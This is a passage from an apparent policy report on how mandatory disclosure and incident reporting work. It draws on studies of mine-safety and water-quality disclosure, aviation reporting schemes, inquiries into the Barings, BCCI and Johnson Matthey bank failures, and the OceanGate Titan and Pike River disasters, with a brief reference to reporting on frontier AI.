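This is an argument for letting officials decide which sites to inspect, which is different from letting firms decide what to disclose. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Good reports and official judgement therefore seem to complement each other. In the earlier example of self-reporting, 100 of 1,000 sites had broken a safety rule, and 200 random inspections found about 20 of them. If filings helped the regulator choose 200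 sites that included 60 of the offenders, the same number of inspections would find about three times as many.

### Publishing what the government already knows

Most before-and-after studies of disclosure laws cover laws that make firms tell the public or investors facts the regulator already has, rather than laws that make firms report to the government.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial reform. The clause requires mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to list serious safety citations in their financial reports. They must also announce any "imminent danger order", among the most serious findings an inspector can make, within four business days. The federal mine inspectorate had been putting its findings online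 since 2000, typically within a day of an inspection, although the senator who proposed the clause said that nothing required safety records to be made public.

The clause therefore gave officials no new information, and the public could already find the records with some effort. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used this to isolate the effect of wider publicity. They compared mines belonging to the 151 owners covered by the clause with mines whose owners were not registered. After the law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Coal mines produced less per hour worked, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue. The published version, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects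 of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, also reported fewer citations and injuries and lower productivity.

Investors seem to have applied the pressure. When an owner announced an imminent danger order, its shares fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, and funds that advertise socially responsible investment reduced theirs the most. Both reactions were weaker when the same kind of finding appeared only on the inspectorate's website.

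The law did not assign mines to the two groups at random, and companies that sell shares to the public may respond to a disaster differently from other companies. Christensen and colleagues checked for this and found that the two groups had followed similar trends for the ten years before the law. The groups had also reacted similarly to a 2006 safety act that covered every mine and, like the later law, followed fatal accidents. Mine operators report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could reflect hidden accidents. Citations are less open to this problem because inspectors write them.

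Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied a US rule that made drinking water suppliers send customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. State regulators already had this information. The study followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Large suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that the rule cut total violations at the large suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can't easily change their water company, so the pressure probably came from complaints and local politics.

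Water suppliers can reduce their violations without making the water cleaner. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found in *Sampling Out* that some Massachusetts suppliers had avoided violations of a rule on bacteria by taking more samples than the law required. A large supplier broke the rule if more than 5% of its monthly samples tested positive, so 3 positive samples out of 40 (7.5%) was a violation. If the supplier then took 20 more samples and all were clean, it had 3 out of 60, or exactly 5%, and was no longer in violation, though the water was the same. A disclosure duty with a numerical trigger gives firms an incentive to do this whenever they control how many tests they run.

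Before-and-after studies can credit a disclosure rule with a change that had another cause, as research on restaurant hygiene grades shows. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, which became one of the best-known findings in research on disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the finding with better data. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced. Illness then declined across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading rules, so the grades could not explain the drop.

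Disclosure laws often follow a disaster, and outcomes tend to improve after an unusually bad year even without a new law. A comparison group helps only if the disaster affected it in the same way. The comparison with the 2006 safety act makes the mining result more convincing, but it can't rule out that the improvement would have happened anyway.

### Why people do not report, and what changes their minds

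Reports to government are harder to study, because researchers have to find out about events that nobody reported. Most attempts have been in medicine. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a national authority. To estimate how many go unreported, researchers search medical records or follow a group of patients closely, then count how many of the side effects they find were reported.

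Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, collected 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. For serious reactions linked to particular drugs, the median was 85%. The studies used very different methods, so neither figure is precise. They also mostly concern busy doctors with little to gain from reporting. A company could report more, because it has staff whose job is to do so, or less, because the news hurts it.

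Drug regulators can still learn a lot from the small share of side effects that doctors report. If a medicine causes liver failure in 1,000 patients and doctors report 6% of the cases, the regulator hears of 60. That is enough to alert it to the problem, but not to establish how common the problem is.

Aviation has gone furthest in encouraging people to report. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

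The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report hazards and mistakes. It soon recognised that people would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has therefore run the scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976. NASA staff read each report, contact the reporter if they have questions, and then remove names and other identifying details. They issue alerts about urgent hazards and keep a public database of the anonymised reports.

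Pilots who report a violation to NASA within ten days also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Kaplow and Shavell's theory helps explain why the offer of immunity works. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that controllers may have seen the deviation on radar, so immunity is worth having. The scheme is voluntary, but it relies on a regulator that can detect and punish violations.

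By the late 2010s the system was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns that these are not a random sample and cannot be used to calculate how often a hazard occurs. There is also no comparison group. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, and no study has isolated how many accidents the reports prevented.

Denmark combined similar protections with a legal duty to report. A 2001 law made it an offence for air traffic controllers not to report incidents, but promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to those who reported promptly. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004) states that Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the scheme and 980 in its first year. Many of the new reports described minor events, but reports of aircraft coming too close together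 also rose, from at most about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Danish airspace is unlikely to have suddenly become three times as dangerous, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of these incidents before.

The Danish figures compare one country before and after a change, and they can't separate the effect of the duty from that of the immunity. Still, they are a rare direct measure of what a government learned by combining the two. They also suggest that officials may badly misread the record of an informal or punitive scheme. Before 2001, a Danish minister could have truthfully told parliament that controllers reported very few incidents, even if many more had gone unreported.

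### Rare harms and few firms

Researchers could detect a 13% fall in mining injuries because such injuries are common. Suppose that five firms run a new kind of venture and together have one serious accident a year. If a disclosure law reduced accidents by 13%, researchers would need more than 400 years of records from before the law, and as many from after it, to distinguish the reduction from chance by the usual statistical standard. The lack of statistical proof that disclosure prevents disasters in such an industry is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't.

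In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that the science of testing AI is too immature for policy to rest only on methods such as randomised trials, which medicine often prioritises, so they also draw on historical cases, modelling and simulations. They favour a system for reporting harmful events once AI models are in use, partly because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome.

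Near misses and minor faults are more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner. If the five firms had 200 near misses a year, a 13% fall would be detectable with about two years of data from before the rule and two from after. But a new disclosure rule can lead firms to report more near misses even as the danger falls, so someone independent has to count at least some of the incidents, as the mine inspectors did.

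Under-reporting also does more damage when events are rare. A drug regulator that hears of 6% of 1,000 cases knows that something is wrong. If an industry has only three serious incidents a year and each has a 6% chance of reaching the regulator, the regulator has an 83% chance of hearing of none. Even if each had a 50% chance, the regulator would hear of none in one year out of eight. An authority that depends on a handful of events needs nearly complete reporting, which goodwill alone has seldom produced.

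Confidentiality is harder to provide in a small industry. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands. In an industry of five firms, a rival or journalist can often guess which one had the accident, even with the names removed. An authority can keep the whole report secret, but then other firms learn less from it. Aviation reporting also relies on individual pilots and controllers, whose interests differ from their employers'. The operator who lowered the pressure by hand when Tarn's valve jammed might have reported the jam to a confidential scheme in January, even if the managers objected.

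Publication may also achieve less at Tarn than it did with mines and water suppliers. Mine owners answered to shareholders, and water suppliers answered to customers who were themselves at risk. Tarn's main customers are factories in other towns, and if its shares aren't traded, bad news can't lower their price. People living near the harbour would have to rely on protest or on the regulator. For a venture like this, a report to an authority that can act on it matters more, though the studies of mines and water provide little evidence about such reports.

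The Gujarat reforms seem easier to transfer, because an auditor who depends on a client has the same conflict of interest whether there are five plants or five hundred. The conflict may be worse with five, since an auditor who loses one client loses a fifth of the market. An authority could assign and pay auditors more easily in a small industry than in a large one, but it may struggle to find enough qualified people who have not worked for the firms. It may also struggle to repeat the auditors' tests, because many newer hazards lack the kind of standard measurement method that exists for pollution in waste water.

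Having few firms does make inspection simpler. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and has to guess which ones to visit. A regulator with five firms can visit them all, so its inspectors mainly need to know where to look once inside. In Tarn's case, a report of the cracks in tank 3 would give an inspector good reason to examine the welds of tank 4.

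## Banking inquiries: informal supervision and its failures

The Bank of England used to supervise British banks largely by talking to them. Before 1979 most companies needed no licence to take deposits, and no statute governed how they then ran the business. The Bank instead operated an informal system, as Lord Steyn explained in the House of Lords case *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2001). When the Wilson Committee reviewed the City of London in the late 1970s, the Bank's *Papers submitted to the Wilson Committee* described powers it used informally, through "recommendations and requests".

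The Bank of England was also the country's central bank, so a firm that ignored its requests risked losing the goodwill of the institution it would turn to for emergency loans. Parliament gave the Bank statutory powers of supervision in 1979 and widened them in 1987, but its informal approach persisted. In the Bank's *Supervision and central banking*, the Deputy Governor described a style of supervision that still emphasised flexibility and consultation under the new law.

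Three banks failed under this system between 1984 and 1995, and each failure led to an official report on the Bank's supervision.

### Johnson Matthey and the duty to report

Johnson Matthey Bankers traded gold and other commodities, and in the early 1980s it began lending heavily to businesses. Its loans grew from £34 million in 1980 to £309 million in March 1984, according to the Bank of England bulletin article *'Don't put all your eggs in one basket'* (Chapman, Miller and colleagues, 2020). Much of the money went to two borrowers. In June 1983 they owed the equivalent of 26% and 17% of the bank's capital, the money available to absorb losses. A year later they owed 76% and 39%, so if neither had repaid anything, the losses would have exceeded the bank's capital by 15%. When the debts began to look doubtful, the bank lent the same borrowers more, hoping their businesses would recover.

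The Bank of England expected banks to report their large exposures to it, meaning large amounts they could lose if one customer failed, but no law required them to. In October 1984 it had to buy Johnson Matthey Bankers, which had failed. Largely because of this failure, Parliament made this disclosure a legal duty in section 38 of the *Banking Act 1987*.

The section required a bank to report any exposure to one customer above 10% of its capital, and to report in advance any planned transaction that would take the exposure above 25%. A bank with capital of £350 million, for example, had to report any exposure above £35 million and give advance notice of any that would exceed £87.5 million. Connected customers counted as one, so a bank could not avoid the thresholds by splitting a loan between companies whose fortunes depended on each other.

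Section 38 allowed large exposures, but the 25% threshold gave supervisors a chance to object before the bank committed the money, and in practice they treated it as a limit. Failure to report was a criminal offence, but the maximum fine was only £2,000 when the Act passed. A bank making loans of that size had much more to fear from losing its authorisation, which the Bank of England had the power to withdraw.

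The Act also let the Bank of England decide how to measure exposures and which kinds of risk to leave out, under principles that it either published or notified to the bank concerned. Supervisors therefore had a formal way to make exceptions.

### BCCI and the limits of trust

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) opened its first London branch in 1972. Its two main banking companies were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but it did little business in either place. The group had offices in more than 60 countries, and no single supervisor could see all of it. In June 1991 its auditor, Price Waterhouse, gave the Bank of England a report that revealed the largest fraud in banking history, and the Bank closed BCCI that summer.

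Lord Justice Bingham, a senior judge, then investigated how the British authorities had supervised BCCI. The government summarised his findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The June report had surprised the Bank of England, but Bingham thought it should not have. He found that Price Waterhouse could have described the elements of the fraud more plainly as they emerged, and that BCCI's majority shareholders could have disclosed what they knew. But the Bank had also failed to follow up leads and had relied for too long on the authorities in Luxembourg.

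Bingham found that the Bank's traditional methods had, on the whole, served the community well. According to the Commons debate in Hansard (1992), they did not suit a bank like BCCI, where trust and frankness were lacking. A supervisor who relies on frank conversation learns least from dishonest bankers, and may not be able to tell that they are dishonest.

Bingham recommended a legal duty on auditors to report relevant information to the Bank of England, and the government accepted this. Until then, only professional guidance had covered such reporting. A stricter duty on BCCI itself would probably have achieved little, since people running a huge fraud are unlikely to report it just because the law requires it. An auditor who speaks up may still lose a client, as in Gujarat, but a legal duty gives him a reason to speak and an excuse that the client cannot easily hold against him.

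Bingham also thought the Bank could have acted on its lack of information, because supervisors were obliged to refuse a licence to any group whose structure prevented them from seeing how it did business. BCCI's structure was already opaque in 1979, when the first Banking Act required it to have a licence. Under this approach, supervisors do not have to prove that a firm is hiding something, because the firm has to show that it is open to supervision.

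Bingham acknowledged that in 1979 nobody had concrete evidence of malpractice. He also wrote that one could only speculate about what would have happened if the Bank had supervised BCCI better. He found no bad faith or cover-up. BCCI's liquidators later sued the Bank and tried to prove much worse conduct than he had found, but abandoned the case in November 2005, on day 256 of the trial (Tomlinson, 2006, *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England*).

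### How Barings escaped the 25% limit

Barings was more than 230 years old and one of the most respected firms in the City of London. By the 1990s the group included a bank, Baring Brothers, a securities company and a small futures business in Singapore. Nick Leeson joined the Singapore business in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He was allowed to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, a low-risk trade because each purchase in one market matches a sale in the other. But he was making large unmatched bets, mainly on Japanese share prices and government bonds. He also ran the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses in a secret account numbered 88888.

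Futures exchanges require traders to deposit money against possible losses, so Barings' deposits grew with its positions. Section 38 should have required Barings to notify the Bank of England before its exposure to an exchange passed 25% of its capital. In 1993 Christopher Thompson, a middle manager in the Bank's supervision division, told Barings informally that it could exceed that level on the Osaka exchange. Barings took this to cover Singapore as well, according to The Independent's *Barings makes case for break-up of the Bank*. *Barings casualties face fines and City blackballing* (Eisenhammer, 1995) reported that the concession removed any limit on how much of its capital Barings could commit to the two exchanges, and that Thompson had not properly documented it or obtained proper authority for it.

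The inquiry called this arrangement an "informal concession", a term that Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, quoted when he presented the findings to the Commons (Hansard, 1995). The inquiry judged the concession an error. It also called it unacceptable that the Bank of England took almost two years to settle the policy questions involved and restore the limit.

On 4 November 1993 Thompson wrote to Barings to confirm another concession, called solo consolidation. The Bank would now supervise Baring Brothers and the securities company as if they were one firm, so lending from one to the other no longer counted as an exposure. Clarke said that this need not have weakened control over money going to Singapore, but at Barings it did. Thompson's superior had questioned whether the arrangement was suitable. Officials later disagreed about who else had known. The inquiry held Thompson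 responsible, but the head of the Securities and Futures Authority, which regulated securities firms, told Eisenhammer that the Bank "collectively clearly knew".

Leeson's hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 nevertheless showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. In January 1995 a senior policy group at the Bank of England decided that the 25% limit should apply, and Thompson told Barings so in a letter dated 1 February. Leeson lost most of the money in the last two weeks of February, as all his markets moved against him.

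Barings went into administration on 26 February. The group had recorded capital of about £350 million. By 27 February its losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions raised them to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). By then Barings had sent £742 million to Singapore, more than twice its capital and more than eight times the amount at which section 38 normally required advance notice.

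Section 38 ranks near the top of the scale of formality, with a named authority, numerical triggers and a criminal penalty. Yet one official's informal assurance was enough to stop it working for almost two years. The effect was much as if an inspector had informally told Tarn Ammonia's director that she need not report valve failures. The duty would still be law, and a minister who read the statute would assume that reports were coming in.

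An informal concession may also protect a firm from the penalty. Brian Sedgemore, a Labour MP, pointed out that the Governor of the Bank of England had told a parliamentary committee that sending more than a bank's whole capital to Singapore without the Bank's permission was a crime. He asked whether the concession prevented a prosecution. Clarke could not tell him and said the Serious Fraud Office would have to decide.

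### Would the limit have saved Barings?

The inquiry could not determine whether the delay in restoring the limit contributed to the collapse. The Independent thought a working limit would have forced Leeson to cut his positions, or might have exposed him earlier. He needed ever larger deposits to keep trading, and from late January he would have struggled to raise them.

Barings' London managers knew how much money they were sending, even though they did not know about the losses. A duty to report the transfers in advance could therefore have worked even while Leeson was lying about his trades. Supervisors would have had an obvious reason to ask why a supposedly low-risk business was using up the bank's capital.

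There are also reasons to doubt that the limit would have been enough. Barings' exposure reports to the Bank of England contained serious and repeated errors. Its managers generally believed that much of the money was a loan to clients. If they had reported it that way, they might have divided it among several clients and stayed below the threshold for each. The Bank of England later rewrote its guidance on identifying the borrower when a bank lends for this kind of trading. The letter of 1 February also did not prevent the losses that followed, although it had less than four weeks to take effect.

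The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded from the speed of Barings' collapse that statistical returns will not generally give supervisors effective early warning of trading losses, so supervisors should examine how a bank measures and controls its risks. About a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day, and even in early February the total was not enough to break the bank. If Barings had filed accurate quarterly returns, the December return would have shown a loss of just over £200 million, which the group might have survived. The bank would have collapsed before the next return was due.

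This is a strong argument against relying on periodic returns, but a bank has to give advance notice whenever it is about to increase its exposure, however recently it filed a return. In Barings' case, such notices would have become more urgent as Leeson asked for more money.

### Who was responsible, and what changed

The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) held Barings' own management responsible. Leeson had systematically deceived his employers, and they had made it easy for him. In 1994, internal auditors recommended that he stop running the office that recorded his trades, but Barings did not act. Managers believed they were lending clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, but they did not ask why, or how a trade with almost no risk could be so profitable.

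The inquiry found no case for wholesale changes to the Banking Act or to the structure of supervision. It thought the Bank of England had been entitled to rely on overseas regulators and on what Barings' managers told it about the firm's profits. Clarke argued that a new supervisory body would probably employ the same people.

The Board was not fully independent of the Bank of England. Parliament had created it after Johnson Matthey to bring outside expertise to the Bank, and the Bank's Governor chaired it. To reduce the conflict of interest, only its independent members examined the Bank's conduct. The Independent still complained that the inquiry had traced responsibility up to the boardroom at Barings but not at the Bank. Thompson, who resigned, was the only official to lose his job.

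Lord Eatwell, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that the words "informal" and "lack of rigour" appeared repeatedly in the reports on Johnson Matthey, BCCI and Barings (Hansard, 1995). He blamed a "culture of complacency" and said that the Bank of England had not visited Barings in three years. He was attacking a Conservative government, and he ended by promising that Labour would soon carry out the review he wanted. But Clarke, his opponent, had also used "informal" and "lack of rigour" when he summarised the findings on Barings. In 1998 a Labour government moved banking supervision to a new body.

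Brian Quinn, the Bank's head of supervision, defended its record by arguing that it had prevented bank failures more effectively and more cheaply than supervisors in North America and the rest of Europe, according to The Herald. Inquiries into failures cannot easily test this claim, because they would not have recorded any cases in which the Bank privately persuaded other bankers to reduce a dangerous loan.

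The inquiry's 17 recommendations to the Bank of England all concerned how the Bank organised its work. Under the new procedures, a head of division had to approve any exception to the rules on large exposures and review it every year, and staff had to report breaches regularly to their superiors. The Governor, a deputy or the executive director in charge of supervision had to approve solo consolidation of a trading business, according to the Bank of England's *Annual Report under the Banking Act for 1995/96* (1996).

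These changes kept the flexibility that Thompson had used but made someone senior answerable for it. British supervisors still grant many exceptions. The 25% threshold is now a true limit, but Chapman and colleagues report that at the end of 2019, 89% of the largest UK banks had permission to exceed it when lending within their own groups in Britain. Each bank must apply for permission, meet set conditions and still report the exposures, so supervisors can find out who has an exception and how much money it covers.

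### An American experiment with voluntary supervision

Between 2004 and 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to supervise the largest American investment banks by agreement. The law let it regulate their brokerage subsidiaries but not their parent companies. In 2004 the SEC offered to let the subsidiaries use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed if the parent companies accepted supervision of the whole group, including regular reports and examinations. The banks had another reason to accept, because European rules would subject them to group-wide supervision in Europe if they had none at home. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

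By late September 2008 the programme had no independent investment banks left to supervise. Bear Stearns had nearly failed in March, and JPMorgan Chase had bought it with the Federal Reserve's help. Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which brought them under compulsory Federal Reserve supervision. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". He said that firms' freedom to withdraw whenever they liked had weakened the supervisors' mandate.

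The SEC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that SEC staff had known about several risks at Bear Stearns but did not make it reduce them. The bank held more mortgage securities than its own limits allowed and had borrowed heavily. Its risk managers were short of staff and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. Bear Stearns had complied with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, so those requirements were probably inadequate.

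Some of the Inspector General's findings resemble what happened at Barings. The programme's rules required external auditors to check the banks' risk controls, but SEC staff, without proper authority, let the banks' internal auditors do it instead. The Inspector General also found no record that staff had discussed with Bear Stearns what would happen if the mortgage market seized up while the mortgages themselves were going bad. The SEC division that ran the programme disputed parts of the report.

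Officials had many of the important facts about Bear Stearns and did not act on them, so Cox's verdict is overstated if it means that voluntary supervision left them uninformed. They may have held back because the firm could leave the programme, as Cox's argument suggests, or they may have misjudged the danger. The Inspector General's evidence does not show which. Compulsory supervision did not guarantee better judgement either. Washington Mutual, a savings bank under compulsory federal supervision, failed the day before Cox closed the programme.

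## Inquiries into a submersible, a mine, an oil well and an airliner

A stricter duty to disclose would not have helped with the risks at Bear Stearns that SEC staff already knew about. After a disaster, it therefore matters whether the regulator was unaware of the danger or knew and did not act. Official inquiries into four disasters outside banking provide evidence of what the company knew, what it told the regulator, what the law required and what needed to change. Because investigators write with hindsight, their reports can make a fact that seemed routine at the time look like an obvious warning.

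### OceanGate's dealings with the Coast Guard

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded more than 3,300 metres down, near the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its operator, OceanGate, was an American company that sold places on deep dives. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, was piloting and died with the others. The hull was a carbon-fibre tube glued to titanium ends. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), no government or certifying body had registered, inspected or certified Titan.

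The Coast Guard inspects American passenger vessels, and a submersible needs a Coast Guard certificate to carry even one paying passenger. But Coast Guard policy limited certified passenger submersibles to a depth of 150 feet, generally considered the deepest that emergency scuba divers can go for a rescue. The Titanic lies at about 12,600 feet, so OceanGate was required to obtain a certificate that the policy did not allow for the dives it wanted to sell.

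Research vessels faced easier requirements. The local Coast Guard office could designate a small vessel as an oceanographic research vessel for two years if it was used only for research or teaching. Policy did not require an inspector to visit the vessel first. The vessel could carry scientists and students but not passengers.

In 2010 OceanGate applied for both a passenger certificate and a research designation for its first submersible, Antipodes, and soon received the designation. In March 2011 Coast Guard engineers asked for pressure calculations and drawings to consider the passenger certificate, but OceanGate never sent them.

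In 2012 OceanGate told the Coast Guard's Miami office that it wanted to charge people for training as submersible pilots. The office decided that these trainees would be passengers, and issued a research letter that allowed only paid crew, scientists and college students on board. A month later OceanGate told the San Francisco office that it would not use the Miami letter and wanted a new one for "discovery dives". When officials asked who would be diving, OceanGate's co-founder said that two of the five people would be VIPs or investors. Officials replied that this could count as carrying passengers. He answered that the dives were more like recreational trips, and the officials promised to look into it. By then the two offices had shared information about the company. Investigators found no record that the San Francisco office ever issued a letter, but OceanGate dived in Monterey Bay that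 September and October.

OceanGate seems to have learned more from informal consultation than the Coast Guard did. The company learned that local offices interpreted the rules differently, and it changed how it described its operations from one office to the next. It called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and routed some of their payments through a non-profit foundation. The board concluded that these customers were still paying passengers under US law.

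OceanGate then largely stopped asking for permission. It ran its second submersible, Cyclops I, for three years in four Coast Guard zones without a research letter. It requested neither a letter nor a certificate for Titan. In 2017 an OceanGate employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush intended to register Titan in the Bahamas and dive in international waters, and said he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard confronted him.

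The Bahamian authorities said they would register a submersible only if a classification society, an independent body that certifies ships, had approved it. OceanGate did not reply, but in 2021 its lawyer told a US federal court that Titan was registered in the Bahamas. OceanGate had also made a false statement in a formal filing to the Coast Guard in 2020, giving Titan's gross tonnage as 26 so that Rush could qualify for a captain's licence. After the accident, the Coast Guard informally estimated the tonnage at 4. Nobody had officially measured Titan, so the licensing office had no independent figure to compare with OceanGate's.

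Some of the most important facts about Titan were public, though the condition of its hull was not. In February 2019 OceanGate argued in a blog post, "Why Isn't TITAN Classed?", that bringing outsiders up to speed on its innovations would slow it down. The company also advertised its Titanic expeditions. Any official who looked could have found out that it was selling deep dives in an uncertified submersible.

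### What OceanGate knew about Titan's hulls

In April 2019 an experienced submersible pilot joined a test dive of Titan to 3,760 metres and heard noises like gunshots. He emailed Rush to warn that part of the hull might be breaking down. On 29 May another pilot inspected the hull and found a crack about four feet long that extended a third of the way round. OceanGate did not tell any government authority, classification society or waiting customer. Two weeks later a news site reported that the company had postponed that summer's expedition because of problems with its support ship. OceanGate eventually scrapped the hull and replaced it.

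Investigators believe layers of the second hull separated at the end of a dive in July 2022. Sensors had recorded a change in how the hull deformed under pressure, but OceanGate plotted deformation against time and missed the change. Plotting it against depth would have made the change easier to see, because a sound hull should deform by about the same amount each time it reaches a given depth. Other sensors, which detected the sound of cracking, had picked up far more noise in 2022 than late in the 2021 season. The board thought anyone reading the dive log could have seen this increase without much engineering expertise.

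OceanGate left Titan outdoors in Newfoundland for most of the following winter. The storage site offered to make a cover for $1,750, but the company did not accept. By the final expedition, OceanGate had no director of engineering.

A duty to report structural damage would have covered the 2019 crack, because OceanGate's managers had seen it and understood that it was serious. The same duty might have produced no report in 2022, because the company had the sensor data but had not worked out what they meant, and could have honestly said that it knew of no damage. Tarn Ammonia's managers were in a similar position with tank 4, which they had never surveyed. The law would have needed to require an independent inspection, or at least a proper analysis of the sensor data, to catch the damage to Titan's second hull.

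OceanGate might also have ignored a duty to report, since it was already breaking the law on passenger certificates. The Coast Guard probably had a better chance of learning about Titan's problems from someone other than the company's management.

### The complaint that nobody investigated

OceanGate's director of marine operations inspected the first Titan before its test dives. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and the next day he argued for more testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him on 23 January.

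Two weeks later he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, that the company had retaliated against him for raising safety concerns, which the Seaman's Protection Act forbids. On 26 February OSHA's investigator emailed the complaint to a Coast Guard official who had previously handled such cases. According to a later forensic examination, the email never arrived. Other OSHA emails to the same official did arrive, and the official forwarded them to the right person.

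OSHA's investigator had a large backlog. In June OceanGate sued its former director, accusing him among other things of giving confidential information to OSHA. The investigator considered this a "big red flag", but OSHA never started its investigation, even though both sides had submitted their evidence. In December the former director withdrew his complaint because of the emotional toll and the lack of progress. The following August OSHA sent the Coast Guard two lists of cases, one showing the OceanGate case as open and the other as settled, but the Coast Guard took no action.

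Experts outside the company were worried too, and in 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practice. The society they had hoped would send it declined to do so formally, but Rush received a draft and phoned to complain. Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to cultivate knowledgeable outsiders like these. But the signatories addressed their letter to the company rather than the Coast Guard, and the former director did not contact the Coast Guard about the hull either.

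The board called the complaint a missed opportunity for early government intervention, which might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic plans. This is plausible but far from certain, because the complaint concerned the first hull and the accident happened five years later in the second. To prevent the accident, the Coast Guard would have needed to keep watching OceanGate after the first hull was replaced. Even so, an inquiry in 2018 would have alerted the Coast Guard's safety staff to an uncertified submersible that its own builders disagreed about.

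OSHA had a warning that it did not follow up, and the warning did not reach the Coast Guard, which had the power to inspect the submersible. The law gave the former director a formal way to complain, but notifying the Coast Guard depended on a single email to one person. OSHA now sends these complaints to a shared mailbox that Coast Guard duty staff monitor, and the Coast Guard has a procedure for tracking them.

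### What the Titan investigators recommended

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) cites 17 safety recommendations, but the report itself numbers 14, plus two administrative ones. The board wanted the Coast Guard to stop designating submersibles as research vessels. It proposed that any submersible with an American builder, owner or operator meet a recognised classification society's standards if it carries anyone besides its owner. It also called for a formal agreement between the Coast Guard and OSHA on whistleblower cases, and for more staff with expertise in new kinds of vessel.

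Two of the proposals would directly give the Coast Guard more information. All American submersibles that do commercial or scientific work would have to register with it, and their operators would have to notify the local office before diving and send it a dive plan and an emergency plan. OceanGate had given rescue services no advance notice of its last expedition, a failure that the NTSB (2025), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also criticised. The support ship reported Titan missing more than eight hours after the implosion. The five people on board had died instantly, but the delay could have been fatal if Titan had only been trapped.

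None of the numbered recommendations specifically requires an operator to report damage to a hull. The board relied instead on classification, under which an independent surveyor examines the vessel during construction and then at regular intervals. This would address the problem of a company misreading its own data. With a register, officials would also know which submersibles exist and could ask why one had no certificate, whereas an operator they have never heard of can avoid contact with them.

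Submersible companies told the board that the 150-foot limit discouraged them from working within the rules and might have encouraged operators like OceanGate to work outside them. Companies have little reason to tell a regulator about new designs if it refuses all of them. The board therefore recommended a review of the guidance. In August 2025 the head of the Coast Guard was still considering which recommendations to accept.

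### Pike River: two inspectors and a policy of negotiation

On 19 November 2010 methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on New Zealand's South Island, and 29 men died. In the 48 days before the explosion, the company had received 21 reports from workers and supervisors of methane at explosive levels and 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels. According to World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented*, the royal commission that investigated blamed the "drive for coal production" before the mine was ready, and concluded that mining should have stopped until the company could manage the risks.

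The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy explained that New Zealand once required mine managers to submit detailed plans at least three months before each year began, and to wait for an inspector's approval before carrying out the work. A 1992 law replaced the special rules for mining with a general duty on employers to take "all practicable steps" to keep workers safe. Many of the new mining regulations issued in 1999 contained the same qualification. For example, a mine had to take all practicable steps to provide a second way out, a requirement the commission thought should have been absolute.

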